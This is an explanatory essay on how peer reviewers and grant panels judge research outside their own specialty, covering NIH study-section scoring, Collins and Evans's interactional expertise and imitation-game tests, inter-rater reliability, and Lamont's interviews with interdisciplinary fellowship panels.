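# How peer reviewers and grant panels judge work outside their own specialty

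## Peer review and the kinds of expertise reviewers bring

Peer review is the practice of having scientists judge other scientists' work before a journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. Routine outside refereeing, anonymity and standard scoring sheets became widespread in many fields only in recent decades, according to Boudreau (2026) in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of 52 experiments that researchers ran inside working review systems. Many reviewers have never worked on the topic they are judging, although Philipps (2024), in *Dealing with potentials and drawbacks of peer review panels*, observes that most people with a stake in science assume only researchers in the same field can judge work soundly. A specialist reviewer does research on the topic of the work under review, while an outside reviewer is usually a scientist who studies something else.

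### How a paper or an application gets judged

A journal editor reads each manuscript and rejects many immediately. The editor sends the rest to referees, usually two or three, who generally remain anonymous to the author. Each referee writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Referees almost never repeat the experiments. Boudreau writes that they judge whether the work is plausible, rigorous and coherent from indirect signs, such as the choice of methods and the fit with what the field already knows.

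A written grant review works in much the same way, except that the research has not been done yet. The reviewer reads a plan, a budget and the applicant's record, then writes an assessment and gives one or more scores. Some funders decide from these reviews alone, while others pass them to a panel that meets to discuss the proposals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, calls its panels study sections. Suppose a study section of twenty scientists receives an application to study how zebrafish regrow damaged heart muscle. The NIH official in charge assigns it to three readers: a researcher who works on zebrafish hearts, one who studies heart failure in mice, and one who builds microscopes. Before the meeting, each reads the whole application, writes a critique and gives a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Their scores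 are 2, 4 and 3. Applications with the weakest preliminary scores usually drop out at this point without discussion.

This application survives, and at the meeting the three readers explain their scores, other members ask questions, and the readers then announce revised scores of 2, 3 and 3. Everybody then votes in private, including the seventeen members who may have read little more than the summary. A member who wants to score outside the readers' range has to tell the panel. NIH averages all the votes and multiplies by ten. If the seventeen side with the zebrafish specialist and vote 2, the final score is 21. If they vote 3, it is about 30. When money is short, that nine-point difference can decide whether the project happens, and in this example it comes entirely from people who never studied the application closely.

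Some other funders include members of the public on their committees alongside scientists, as *Role, function, and expectations of research funding committees* (2025) describes.

### Why outside reviewing is unavoidable

Funders can't send every application only to people who do the same research, because there are too few of them. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) write that the "core-set" of a scientific dispute, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on it, is often just a dozen people or half a dozen groups. Once a funder excludes the applicant, the applicant's co-authors and former students, and the rivals who would gain from a rejection, hardly anyone may be left.

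Panel members also have many applications to read. If twenty members review sixty applications, with three readers for each, that makes 180 readings, or nine per member. It is unlikely that nine applications would arrive in every member's specialty, so some members will probably have to judge work outside their own.

Broader field labels don't help much, because two people with the same job title may know quite different things. Boudreau argues that expertise at the frontier comes from long investment in particular methods, datasets and concepts, and small differences in training can lead two reviewers to notice different parts of the same proposal. Being an outsider is therefore a matter of degree, usually called intellectual distance, which is how little a reviewer's past work overlaps with the work under review. The mouse researcher reviewing the zebrafish application is probably closer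 to it than the microscope builder, though the microscope builder might well be closer on a question about imaging.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Much of the debate about what people can know of a specialty outside their own uses terms from Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University. Contributory expertise is the ability to do research in a specialty, which people gain by practising it. Interactional expertise is fluency in a specialty's language and arguments without the ability to do its research. People gain it by talking at length with the specialty's members.

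The second idea has grown more demanding over time. In 2002 Collins and Evans, thinking of sociologists like themselves, asked only for enough expertise to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse them sociologically. Their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) treats the ability as mastery of a language, which takes immersion among its speakers. PratiScienS's *Fiches Bibliographiques* (2012), a set of French reading notes, quotes the book's point that such a person can understand and discuss scientific things but "is still not able to do scientific things". The notes also quote Collins and Evans on how expertise can fade when someone spends time away from the group, which suggests that a referee who left a specialty fifteen years ago may have lost much of theirs.

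In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that nobody learns to do an experiment by talking about it, but that a person can learn to understand it that way, well enough to match a practitioner's technical judgement. About ten years earlier, Collins had tested his own fluency in gravitational-wave physics against that of physicists. Collins and Evans also point out that people who do the research normally speak its language too. The interesting cases for peer review are therefore people who speak the language but don't do the research.

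The National Association of Scholars' review, *Rethinking Expertise, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans*, says the book counts peer reviewers in funding agencies among the interactional experts. Physics World's review, *Spot the physicist*, explains that physicists who referee a paper or judge a grant proposal are not doing experiments at that moment, so they draw on their command of the field's language. In their 2015 paper, Collins and Evans go further and say that peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without interactional expertise.

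Collins and Evans argue this from the nature of the task. They did not count referees or check how many could talk competently with the specialists whose work they were judging. A microscope builder on a heart panel may have spent years talking to heart researchers, or may have first encountered the subject in the application.

The book's classification of expertise also fits referees a little awkwardly. One reader's notes on it, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), list peer review as an example of "downward discrimination". In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) explain that term as using one's own understanding, which may be limited, to spot people who know still less. That describes a specialist catching a beginner's mistake, but an outside reviewer is more often judging an applicant who knows the topic better. Collins, Evans and Weinel also call reviewers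 and committee members primarily interactional experts, then concede that they clearly contribute to the science, and do not resolve the tension. A review of the book in American Scientist raises the same difficulty, noting that grant panels, critics and patent lawyers all play a part in a scientific result and that scientific organisations themselves argue over whose part counts as a contribution.

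*Physics World*'s reviewer argues that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had learned to talk like the specialists, because the physicist knows the mathematics, the instruments and how to handle data. Collins and Evans call what such a physicist brings "referred expertise", meaning experience of research in one field that helps a person judge another. In 2002 they saw little value in it between distant fields, writing that scientists who speak about fields far from their own nearly always rely on myths about science. Yet in the same paper they argued that managers of large projects need experience of research in some related science. By 2016 Collins and colleagues held that technical expertise carries over to a new field only if the person has at least interactional expertise there.

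The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Very few referees are sociologists, so in practice an editor chooses between outside scientists who know the field's language well and those who don't. Both sides could agree on which to prefer, but neither offers evidence of how much worse the less fluent reviewers would do.

### What an outside reviewer may be doing

A microscope builder who gives a zebrafish application a 3 may have understood the content, trusted a colleague who understood it, or relied on signals such as the applicant's record, and the score sheet doesn't show which.

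Reviewers can usefully judge parts of a proposal without understanding all of it. The microscope builder can tell whether the proposed camera is fast enough to follow a beating heart, and anyone with scientific training can check whether one part of a plan contradicts another. Panel members also learn from each other. Philipps cites interviews by Peterson and Husu in which a panelist explained that talk during breaks let people who were "not really into" an area learn what the others found difficult about it. Such talk provides a very small amount of interactional expertise, far less than the years of immersion that Collins and Evans have in mind would provide. Panelists who met by video missed these conversations, particularly for proposals outside their core areas.

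Trust works differently, because the reviewer adopts another person's verdict without the reasons behind it. Panels have a custom of deference to expertise, which means letting the member closest to a topic judge it for the group. Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, found this custom among the rules that fellowship panelists regard as fair. Trust is often sensible, but it makes votes less independent. If the seventeen other members vote 2 because the zebrafish specialist did, all eighteen votes reflect the specialist's opinion.

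Signals are facts about people and institutions that people use in place of judging the science itself. In 2002 Collins and Evans listed some, such as whether a claim comes from within the right social networks, whether its author has made unreliable claims before, and whether the claim looks self-serving. Specialists use signals too. Collins and colleagues reprint a list of the grounds on which gravitational-wave scientists judged each other's experimental results, which includes a past working partnership, a history of failures, inside information, the prestige of the university, and nationality. These grounds range from decent evidence to what looks like plain prejudice.

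Insiders at least know the people in their field, but an outside reviewer sees a list of publications and cannot always tell which of them the field takes seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it would have looked like any other scientific paper, but gravitational-wave physicists ignored it. Collins and Evans use the episode to argue that a person with interactional expertise must at least know, without a formal explanation, which publications the specialists find credible. Collins and colleagues note that citation counts may identify established papers but would be a poor early indicator for new work.

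### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers who study review mostly measure two things, and it is easy to take one for the other.

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from reviewers or chance. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between applications ÷ total variance in scores

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in scores comes from differences between the applications, and the rest from which reviewers read them and from chance. With an ICC of 0.75, differences between the applications account for three quarters of the variation. The ICC is also roughly the correlation to expect between the scores of two reviewers who rate the same applications separately.

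Averaging reviewers' scores improves reliability. The mean of *n* independent scores has a reliability of *n* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC). With an ICC of 0.2, three reviewers reach 0.43, and it takes twelve to reach 0.75. Members who copy the specialist's score add nothing, because their scores aren't independent. The ICC also depends on the pool of applications. If a funder removes the weakest applications beforehand, the rest differ less from each other and the ICC drops, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

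Predictive validity is how well review scores forecast what the research later achieves. Researchers usually estimate it by correlating the scores with a later result, such as publications or citations. However, citations are a rough measure of scientific value, and funders mostly learn the outcomes of only the projects they paid for, since many rejected projects are never carried out.

Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. In this invented example, three reviewers score five applications, with 1 as the best score, and all five projects go ahead regardless of their scores.

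| Application | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Mean score | Rank by achievement ten years later (1 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 1 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 2 |

The ICC is about 0.94, far higher than the 0.75 above. But the rank correlation between the mean scores and later achievement is −0.6, where +1 would be a perfect forecast and 0 no forecast. A funder with money for two projects would have picked A and B, the two that achieved least. Something like this could happen if all three reviewers had learned the same methods from the same teachers and marked down anything unfamiliar. Boudreau similarly argues that in mature areas, shared training leads reviewers to make correlated judgements.

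Low agreement limits accuracy. Under the standard assumptions of test theory, one reviewer's score cannot correlate with any later outcome more strongly than the square root of the ICC, or about 0.45 for an ICC of 0.2. Still, some disagreement may be informative. If the mouse researcher doubts the biology and the microscope builder likes the imaging, their scores differ because each saw something real, and a good discussion could combine the two. Boudreau expects such disagreement even in a healthy system, along with a loose relation between scores and later results, because nobody can observe the true quality of new work at the time of review. He interprets the experiments as showing that peer review is more dependable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good submissions.

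This account leaves open how much peer review is done by people who understand a field's language but can't do its research, and whether that practice would hold up when AI produces the research. An outside reviewer who relies on an applicant's record or fluent use of the field's vocabulary assumes that these accompany the ability to do the work, as they often have with human applicants.

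## A sociologist tested against gravitational-wave physicists

Harry Collins began interviewing physicists who look for gravitational waves in 1972, for a doctorate in sociology. These waves are tiny ripples in spacetime from events such as the merging of two black holes. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including other sociologists. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) writes that he could discuss the subject well over lunch, although he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He believed that this fluency, which he calls interactional expertise, was enough for reasonable technical judgements, and that peer reviewers are in a similar position.

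Collins tested his fluency with an imitation game, which resembles the Turing test but uses people in place of the computer. A member of a group puts written questions to two hidden people, one a fellow member and the other pretending to be one. Here, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field answered. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked him as the real physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news-agency summary of Jim Giles's report in *Nature*, gives the same figures.

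The rules helped him, because they banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate. Collins and Evans explain in their 2015 paper that they also edited out obvious signs of style and had the judges concentrate on substance. These rules are sensible for a test of technical conversation, but a referee has to deal with whatever mathematics is in the manuscript.

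The two wrong guesses are weak evidence that Collins sounded more like a physicist than the physicist did, because two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The seven undecided judges are better evidence that he could pass for one. But all nine read the same answers from the same two people, so the test covers only one unusually well-prepared sociologist and one physicist.

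### One question worked through

Lecture slides by Collins from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences reproduce four of the seven questions with both answers. One question is whether a laser interferometer could measure the effect of a gravitational wave that, in an imagined theory, makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular.

A laser interferometer splits a beam of light, sends the halves down two arms at right angles, and recombines them after they bounce off mirrors. The recombined light shows any difference in how much the two arms have changed in length. An ordinary gravitational wave from overhead turns a circle into an ellipse, so one arm gets longer while the other gets shorter. If the circle only grows, both arms lengthen equally and the difference is zero.

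Answer A was yes, as long as one adds the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them. According to this answer, a single arm would also work if one could time the light's round trip accurately enough. Answer B was that it depends on where the wave comes from, with no signal from a source on the plane that bisects the angle between the arms and the strongest signal from a source in line with one of the arms.

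Some geometry shows that both answers are reasonable. Suppose the ring lies at right angles to the direction in which the wave travels. A wave travelling straight along an arm then doesn't stretch it, and in general an arm stretches in proportion to sin²α, where α is the angle between the arm and the wave's direction. If β is the angle for the other arm, the interferometer's usual signal is proportional to

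sin²α − sin²β

For a wave from overhead, both angles are 90°, so the signal is 1 − 1 = 0. For a wave along the second arm, α is 90° and β is 0°, so the signal is 1, the largest possible value. For a wave from anywhere on the bisecting plane, the angles are equal and the signal is zero. Answer B is right about all of this, but it omits a second plane, at right angles to the first, where the signal is also zero.

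A person can reach answer B without the formula if they know that the instrument compares the lengths of its arms and that this wave doesn't stretch things along its own path. They could pick up both facts in conversation and work out the rest by picturing it. Finding the second plane is harder without the algebra.

The slides label the answers only A and B. In a forum thread called *Faking It*, an anonymous physicist who had heard Collins speak recalled that the real physicist gave the one-arm answer, which would mean Collins wrote B. The poster also recalled that the judges had expected a "no" and preferred Collins's answer, although the physicist was right. The poster was paraphrasing from memory a week after the talk and simplified answer B, so this is weak evidence. If the account is accurate, though, some specialists marked down a correct answer because it wasn't the usual one.

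### The control experiments and the score

If judges fail to spot a pretender, the test may be too easy to pass. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, therefore ran the game with groups that have one-sided contact. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while most people with normal colour vision rarely hear about colour blindness. People with perfect pitch, who can name a note on hearing it, live among people who can't, but few people without perfect pitch live among people who have it. If fluency comes from talk, colour-blind people should pass as colour-seeing, and people without perfect pitch should fail to pass as having it.

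Both things happened. The Cardiff group later expressed such results as an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all judgements

The bottom line includes judges who couldn't decide. A ratio of 1 means that every judge found the pretender, and 0 is what guessing would produce on average. Collins's own test gives (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.2. In a later experiment on blindness, judges facing sighted people who pretended to be blind made 12 more right guesses than wrong ones in 14 judgements, for a ratio of 0.86. When blind people pretended to be sighted, the surplus was only 7 in 56, or 0.13. Collins's slides give these ratios:

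| Experiment | Pretenders who had lived among the group they imitated | Ratio | Pretenders who mostly had not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind people posing as colour-seeing | 0.05 | Colour-seeing people posing as colour-blind | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | People with perfect pitch posing as people without it | 0.00 | People without perfect pitch posing as having it | 0.73 |
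| Sight | Blind people posing as sighted | 0.13 | Sighted people posing as blind | 0.86 |

So the game can detect pretenders, at least on these topics, but the exact ratios are less certain. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a web page about a larger, later project, says that one early aim was to find out how many runs it takes before the ratio stops changing much between repeats.

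The comparison is also generous to reviewers, because blind people have talked with sighted people all their lives, and few panel members can have had as much contact with specialists in the fields they judge.

### Whether fluency needs practice

Collins and Evans also make a claim that goes beyond these results, the strong interactional hypothesis: someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become as fluent as they are, so that no test in words could tell them apart. Collins and Evans say they didn't really believe this when they began testing blind people in 2007, and were surprised not to find the point where it failed. They admit that the hypothesis is very hard to test, because a person who fails may not have had enough conversation, and a person who passes may have learned from something else.

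The main philosophical objection is that understanding depends on having a body and using it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticising artificial intelligence, held that people become experts through practice. Much of his argument with Collins concerned Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who was blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet spoke fluently. Collins took this as evidence that people can learn from talk what they cannot learn by doing. The philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, from which she could work out the rest. In an exchange summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications*, he challenged Collins to show how a being without a body could become fluent in any language.

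Collins answers by distinguishing the group from the individual. There would be no language of tennis if nobody could play, but one person can learn it from players without ever holding a racket. This argument fits reviewers fairly well, since they join a conversation already under way among practitioners. It doesn't prove that talk alone is enough, and Collins and Evans accept that Sacks's account of Madeleine is unreliable evidence because he wrote it for another purpose.

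Rodrigo Ribeiro, a co-author of the 2006 experiments, later became a critic. He and Francisco Lima argued in 2016 that the kind of contact people have with a practice determines what they can understand of it. They distinguished between talk alone, talk while close enough to watch, and doing the work. Collins and Evans (2016) replied in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that watching may speed up learning without being necessary. Ribeiro and Lima reported that trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace, but Collins and Evans objected that this didn't show whether longer and more intensive conversation would have worked as well.

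Ribeiro and Lima also argued that the imitation game measures the judges more than the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know what other people wrongly believe about colour blindness, for example that colour-blind drivers read traffic lights by position, and can use this to set trick questions. Colour-seeing judges have no similar misconceptions to use. Collins and Evans concede that the judge's skill affects the result. But they reply that colour-blind judges must have learned those misconceptions through talk, so this knowledge is also interactional expertise, and that a pretender facing a weak judge still has to give plausible answers.

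I would give this last point partly to each side.

 A low ratio can come from a fluent pretender or from a judge who asks poor questions, and the ratio alone can't separate them.

Collins's success with the physicists can't settle the dispute over practice either, because he had visited laboratories and detector sites, where he could watch the work, as well as talking to them. Whether talk alone is enough matters less for peer review, since nearly every reviewer has done research of some kind. The more relevant question is whether research in a neighbouring field can make up for a lack of conversation with the specialists, and Collins's second test provides some evidence on that.

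### The second test

By 2015 Collins was attending about one of the field's meetings a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions, and this time nine people answered them: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from their department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum total of 32. Two physicists from other specialties, theoretical optics and particle physics, later marked the answers.

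| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by two social scientists new to the subject | Marked by one outside physicist | Marked by the other outside physicist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 | 25 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
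| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 17 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and put the astronomers and astrophysicists barely above the social scientists. The best of those astronomers worked in the same department as the specialists and had learned about the field from seminars, popular articles and "papers that I've read as a member of peer review and policy committees". This astronomer had therefore reviewed work related to gravitational waves, but belonged to a group whose answers the specialists found mostly unconvincing.

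This is evidence against the argument in *Physics World* that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who talks like the specialists. It isn't conclusive, because the groups had two or three members each, and an astronomer who can't explain a detector's noise may still notice a bad statistical analysis that Collins would miss.

Reviewing is more like marking the answers than writing them. Collins's marks separated the specialists from the astronomers by ten points, about as clearly as the specialists' marks did. One outside physicist separated the two groups by seven points but placed Collins with the non-specialists, which puzzled Collins, who thought style might be the reason. The other outside physicist gave almost everyone the same mark. Two markers are far too few for a general estimate, but these two differed greatly, and an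 editor choosing between them would have had no obvious way to know which one could recognise a specialist's answer.

Collins also made a mistake that a lapsed specialist could easily make. One question asked why a future detector should go underground. Part of the reason is to escape small changes in the gravitational pull on its mirrors. Collins attributed these changes mainly to wind altering the density of the air, and he thought the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since come to see tiny seismic ripples in the ground as the serious problem, and escaping those requires a much deeper site. As a referee, he would have marked down a correct proposal because it disagreed with his outdated knowledge.

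### Passing as a member and judging a member's work

The 2006 test measured whether Collins could answer like a member of the field. He didn't have to find the flaw in an experiment or choose between two good proposals. In the 2015 marking he had to recognise good answers, but those answers ranged from expert to poor. A panel that has already dropped its weakest applications has to make finer distinctions, on questions that nobody has answered yet. A referee must also decide what to ask, but in both tests a physicist had already chosen the questions.

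In an argument in 2000, Collins did something more like refereeing. Barry Barish, then director of the American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, told him that a forty-metre prototype had already achieved low enough noise, and that the greater length of the planned four-kilometre detectors would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration that the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, so Collins asked whether the new configuration could bring new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but he considered such noise a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

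Collins had found a real gap in the argument, helped by the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist whose case he was presenting. But Collins and Evans quote his later conclusion that interactional expertise is almost never enough for a judgement of this kind. Barish had to act on his view and take responsibility for it, while nothing depended on what Collins thought. Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He calls that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

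This limits what the experiments can support. Even if Collins and Evans are right that peer review is impossible without interactional expertise, that would show only that reviewers need fluency, not that fluency is enough. A panel member also has a vote, which Collins did not have in his argument with Barish.

Researchers also disagree about how much fluency reviewers need. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) want a broader definition of interactional expertise that covers anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with the specialists, and they point out that the imitation game may set an impossibly high standard. Collins and Evans agree that a person can have interactional expertise without passing the game, but they don't want to lower the standard very much, and they suggest asking how long the person has spent talking with the core specialists. Probably few outside reviewers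 would meet a strict standard, and although many would meet a loose one, Collins's success after a decade of immersion is poor evidence of how well those reviewers judge.

Reviewers also need to know whom to believe, an ability Collins calls domain-specific discrimination. The physicists he asked had used it to dismiss Weber's 1996 paper without reading it, but the same paper passed a physics preprint server's automated screening in 2015. Collins felt the loss of this ability more than any other. Of the 45 people whose emails he saved in the first two days after the September 2015 detection, he roughly knew only 20. A few years earlier, he would have known perhaps 40. He could fill a gap in his technical knowledge with a phone call or a few emails, but learning the competence and biases of the people in the field takes years.

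## How American fellowship panels judge across disciplines

A panel member who doesn't know whom to believe in a distant field can ask a colleague on the panel. Michèle Lamont, a sociologist at Harvard, studied how academics do this on American panels that award fellowships, which pay scholars to work on their own research. Historians, literary scholars, economists and others sit on these panels and judge proposals from all their fields. Many of the proposals also mix disciplines. Laudel points out in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel* that a peer is normally somebody who works on similar topics in the same field, and that a proposal combining fields in a new way has no peers in that sense.

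Lamont reported the study in her book *How Professors Think* (2009) and in papers with Grégoire Mallard and Joshua Guetzkow. Nearly all the panelists believed that their panel had been fair and found the best proposals. The researchers wanted to know how panelists could believe this when they disagreed about what good research is and often couldn't understand each other's fields.

### The interviews

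The study covered 12 panels in five competitions. The Social Science Research Council, the American Council of Learned Societies and the Woodrow Wilson National Fellowship Foundation ran three of them. An anonymous foundation and a society of fellows at a leading university ran the other two. Some competitions supported doctoral students and others professors.

Lamont's team carried out 81 interviews. Of these, 66 were with 49 panelists, 17 of whom were interviewed twice because they served in both years of the study. The other 15 were with panel chairs and with program officers, who run the competitions for the funders. Some accounts of the study give the number of panelists instead of the number of interviews. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow 2009) says 19 panelists were interviewed twice, but that would make 68 panelist interviews rather than 66, so the 17 in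 the earlier paper must be right.

The 49 panelists included 14 historians, eight scholars of English, six sociologists, six political scientists and five anthropologists, but only two economists and one biologist. All did research, and the funders had chosen them partly for their appreciation of interdisciplinary work. They met at the final stage, after other readers had rejected many applications.

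Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and usually took place within a few days or weeks of the meeting. The interviewer, who had also served on such panels, asked what each person had argued for and against particular proposals, and how some low-ranked proposals got funded. The team had the rankings panelists submitted before meeting, so it could ask about specific changes.

Direct observation was harder because funders keep these discussions confidential. The researchers sat in on only three or four meetings (the papers differ on the number), and they used their notes mainly to prompt people in the interviews. Most of the evidence is therefore what panelists remembered and were willing to say. Asking several people about the same dispute partly guards against a one-sided account, but it can't reveal what none of them noticed.

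The team had also hoped to study single-discipline panels at the National Science Foundation. The foundation's lawyers blocked access on privacy grounds, so the American study has no comparison group of specialists judging their own field.

### Four customary rules

Although all panelists' opinions formally have equal weight, Lamont and colleagues found that panelists follow customs that give some much more weight than others.

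One historian wanted to challenge a colleague's view of some proposals on Russia. The colleague, whom she respected, said that there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian and that the proposal was fairly banal. The historian deferred to the colleague's expertise because she could not reasonably have known about those books.

Under the norm of disciplinary sovereignty, panelists defer to a colleague on that colleague's whole discipline. One historian, the only one on the panel, had to explain a research strategy that the applicants had not spelled out because any historian would find it obvious. The others gave the explanation so much weight that the historian felt uncomfortable, thinking "I hope I'm doing this right". The weakness of this rule is that one historian may end up speaking for all of history, although an expert on modern America could be nearly as much of an outsider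 to medieval China as an economist on the panel.

Methodological pluralism means that panelists treat different methods as legitimate and don't use the meeting to argue about which is best. One evaluator found political scientists' plans too diagrammatic, but he didn't mark them down for lacking the self-reflection and interpretation that other disciplines value.

Cognitive contextualization means judging a proposal by the standards of its own field. One anthropologist gave a high rating to a political scientist whose project was unusually anthropological. She said she would have rated it lower if an anthropologist had submitted it, because it included too little fieldwork for an anthropologist, though an enormous amount for a political scientist.

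The rule matters even for criteria that sound universal. In *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels*, Lamont and Guetzkow (2016) report 217 mentions of originality in interviews with panelists. Social scientists meant an original method in 27% of their mentions, compared with 4% for humanities scholars. Historians most often meant an original approach, such as asking a new question about familiar material. An economist who looks only for new methods could therefore dismiss a history proposal that historians find highly original.

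Mallard and colleagues contrast this rule with an idea they attribute to several earlier writers, including Collins and Evans. In this view, evaluators reach fair decisions by translating their own standards into general ones that apply to all work. The panelists said they did the reverse and looked for the standards that suited each proposal.

This still seems to require some interactional expertise. The anthropologist had to know roughly how much fieldwork political scientists do, which she could have learned by reading their work or talking to them. A panelist without that knowledge has to ask a specialist what the field's standards are, and can then check only whether the specialist applies them consistently.

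### Four styles of argument

Mallard and colleagues also sorted the panelists' remarks about theory and method into four styles. The styles differ on whether personal, political or practical concerns can justify a piece of research, or only intellectual ones can. They also differ on whether research should preserve the detail of a case or simplify it to find something more general.

| Style | Reasons for research it favours | Method it favours | Humanities (14 panelists) | History (14) | Social sciences (21) | All (49) |
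|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructivist | Personal, political or social | Close attention to detail | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Comprehensive | Intellectual | Close attention to detail | 12 | 11 | 15 | 38 |
| Positivist | Intellectual | Testing general hypotheses | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Utilitarian | Usefulness for real problems | Testing general hypotheses | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The numbers show how many panelists used each style at least once. Some used two, and the biologist counts among the social scientists.

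Suppose an applicant wants to spend a year in a mining town where people refuse to leave although the water is polluted. (This example is invented.) A constructivist might like her plan to discuss how her own childhood in such a town affects what she notices. A panelist who prefers the comprehensive style might find that self-indulgent and want a close account of the town's history, informed by theories about why people become attached to places. A positivist would probably ask her to add a second town whose residents did leave, and to state what evidence would prove her wrong. A utilitarian would want the comparison too, but would ask how it could help officials who have to clean up the water or move people.

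These panelists could all fully understand the proposal and still disagree about it, so a low score from an outside reviewer doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer missed something. In the actual panels, agreement was probably easier because more than three quarters of the panelists used the comprehensive style.

The figures also give reason to doubt how often panelists switched standards. If they regularly judged each field by its own criteria, many of them should have used several styles, but 31 of the 49 used only one. Mallard and colleagues explain this partly by noting that some panelists kept quiet about other fields. A positivist political scientist, for example, said he had trouble judging history and tended to "shut up on the history ones". Many panelists seem to have respected other fields' standards by staying out of the discussion, which requires much less knowledge than applying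 them. The count is rough because it comes from what panelists happened to say in interviews that did not cover every proposal.

### A philosophy proposal that split a panel

The panels' rules are easiest to see when somebody breaks them. Mallard and colleagues describe three serious conflicts in the 12 panels. The first was about a philosophy proposal.

A political theorist supported one proposal, but an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance languages opposed it and considered themselves just as qualified to judge it. The Romance scholar complained that the applicant had made the intellectual mistake of treating the topic as a universal phenomenon.

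The theorist tried to answer the critics by their own standards rather than argue that philosophers are supposed to look for universal truths. He said that the applicant knew the dangers of universalizing, placed the literature in its historical setting and paid attention to complexity. He also praised the applicant's immersion in the literature, much as an anthropologist might praise immersion in fieldwork. He then argued that the panel should apply these standards less strictly to a philosophy proposal than to work in the critics' own fields.

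The critics were not persuaded. One said they always deferred to people with expertise, but this applicant was "stepping outside of his field and into mine". The critics wanted the detailed analysis that their own disciplines would require. They also felt the theorist ignored their objections and treated them as non-specialists who knew too little to judge.

The argument became personal. A scholar of literature admitted to a general prejudice against political theory but accepted concrete theory. The theorist was amazed, and asked in his interview how people would have reacted if he had announced a dislike of literary studies. The program officer finally called a vote, which was very unusual on these panels. At lunch the theorist sat alone, and the officer went over to listen to his case again. The officer told him that the others had made real arguments and were not attacking him or his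 discipline. The theorist still thought the panel had made the wrong decision, but he could accept that fair discussion was still possible.

Both sides could claim to be following the rules. The theorist wanted the panel to judge philosophy by philosophical standards, and the critics wanted authority over the part that involved their fields. Panelists can defer to a specialist only when they agree on who the specialist is, and a proposal that crosses disciplines can fall within several panelists' specialties.

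In another conflict, a geographer had written that she would "measure" a change. An economist took this to mean quantitative measurement and objected that she had no method for it. A historian thought she meant a qualitative assessment and accused the economist of imposing his discipline's standards. The economist replied that he was holding her to her own words. The panel had about seven minutes for the proposal, too little to settle what she meant. It funded the proposal without reaching agreement, and the historian believed the proposal would have failed if he hadn't "thrown a fit".

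Everyone in that discussion knew the word "measure", but they disagreed about what a geographer would mean by it. Someone with more interactional expertise in geography might have settled the question quickly, and the applicant could have too if she had been in the room.

In the third conflict, a political scientist called a proposal ideological and a historian defended it. The chair asked two panelists who had not read the proposal to read it during a break. Both disliked it, and the historian gave way. Two fresh readings are a better check than two more votes from people who have only heard the argument, but these readers were in a hurry and had already seen how strongly their colleagues felt.

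### How specialists win trust

A panelist who defers to a specialist also has to trust that the specialist isn't just helping friends or promoting a discipline. Lamont and colleagues found that specialists earn this trust partly by criticising work from their own field. Many panelists said they were harder on proposals they knew how to judge and more generous to those they didn't. One chair claimed that adding Middle East specialists to a panel reduced the number of Middle East proposals that got through. This was the chair's impression rather than a count, but several panelists described the same tendency.

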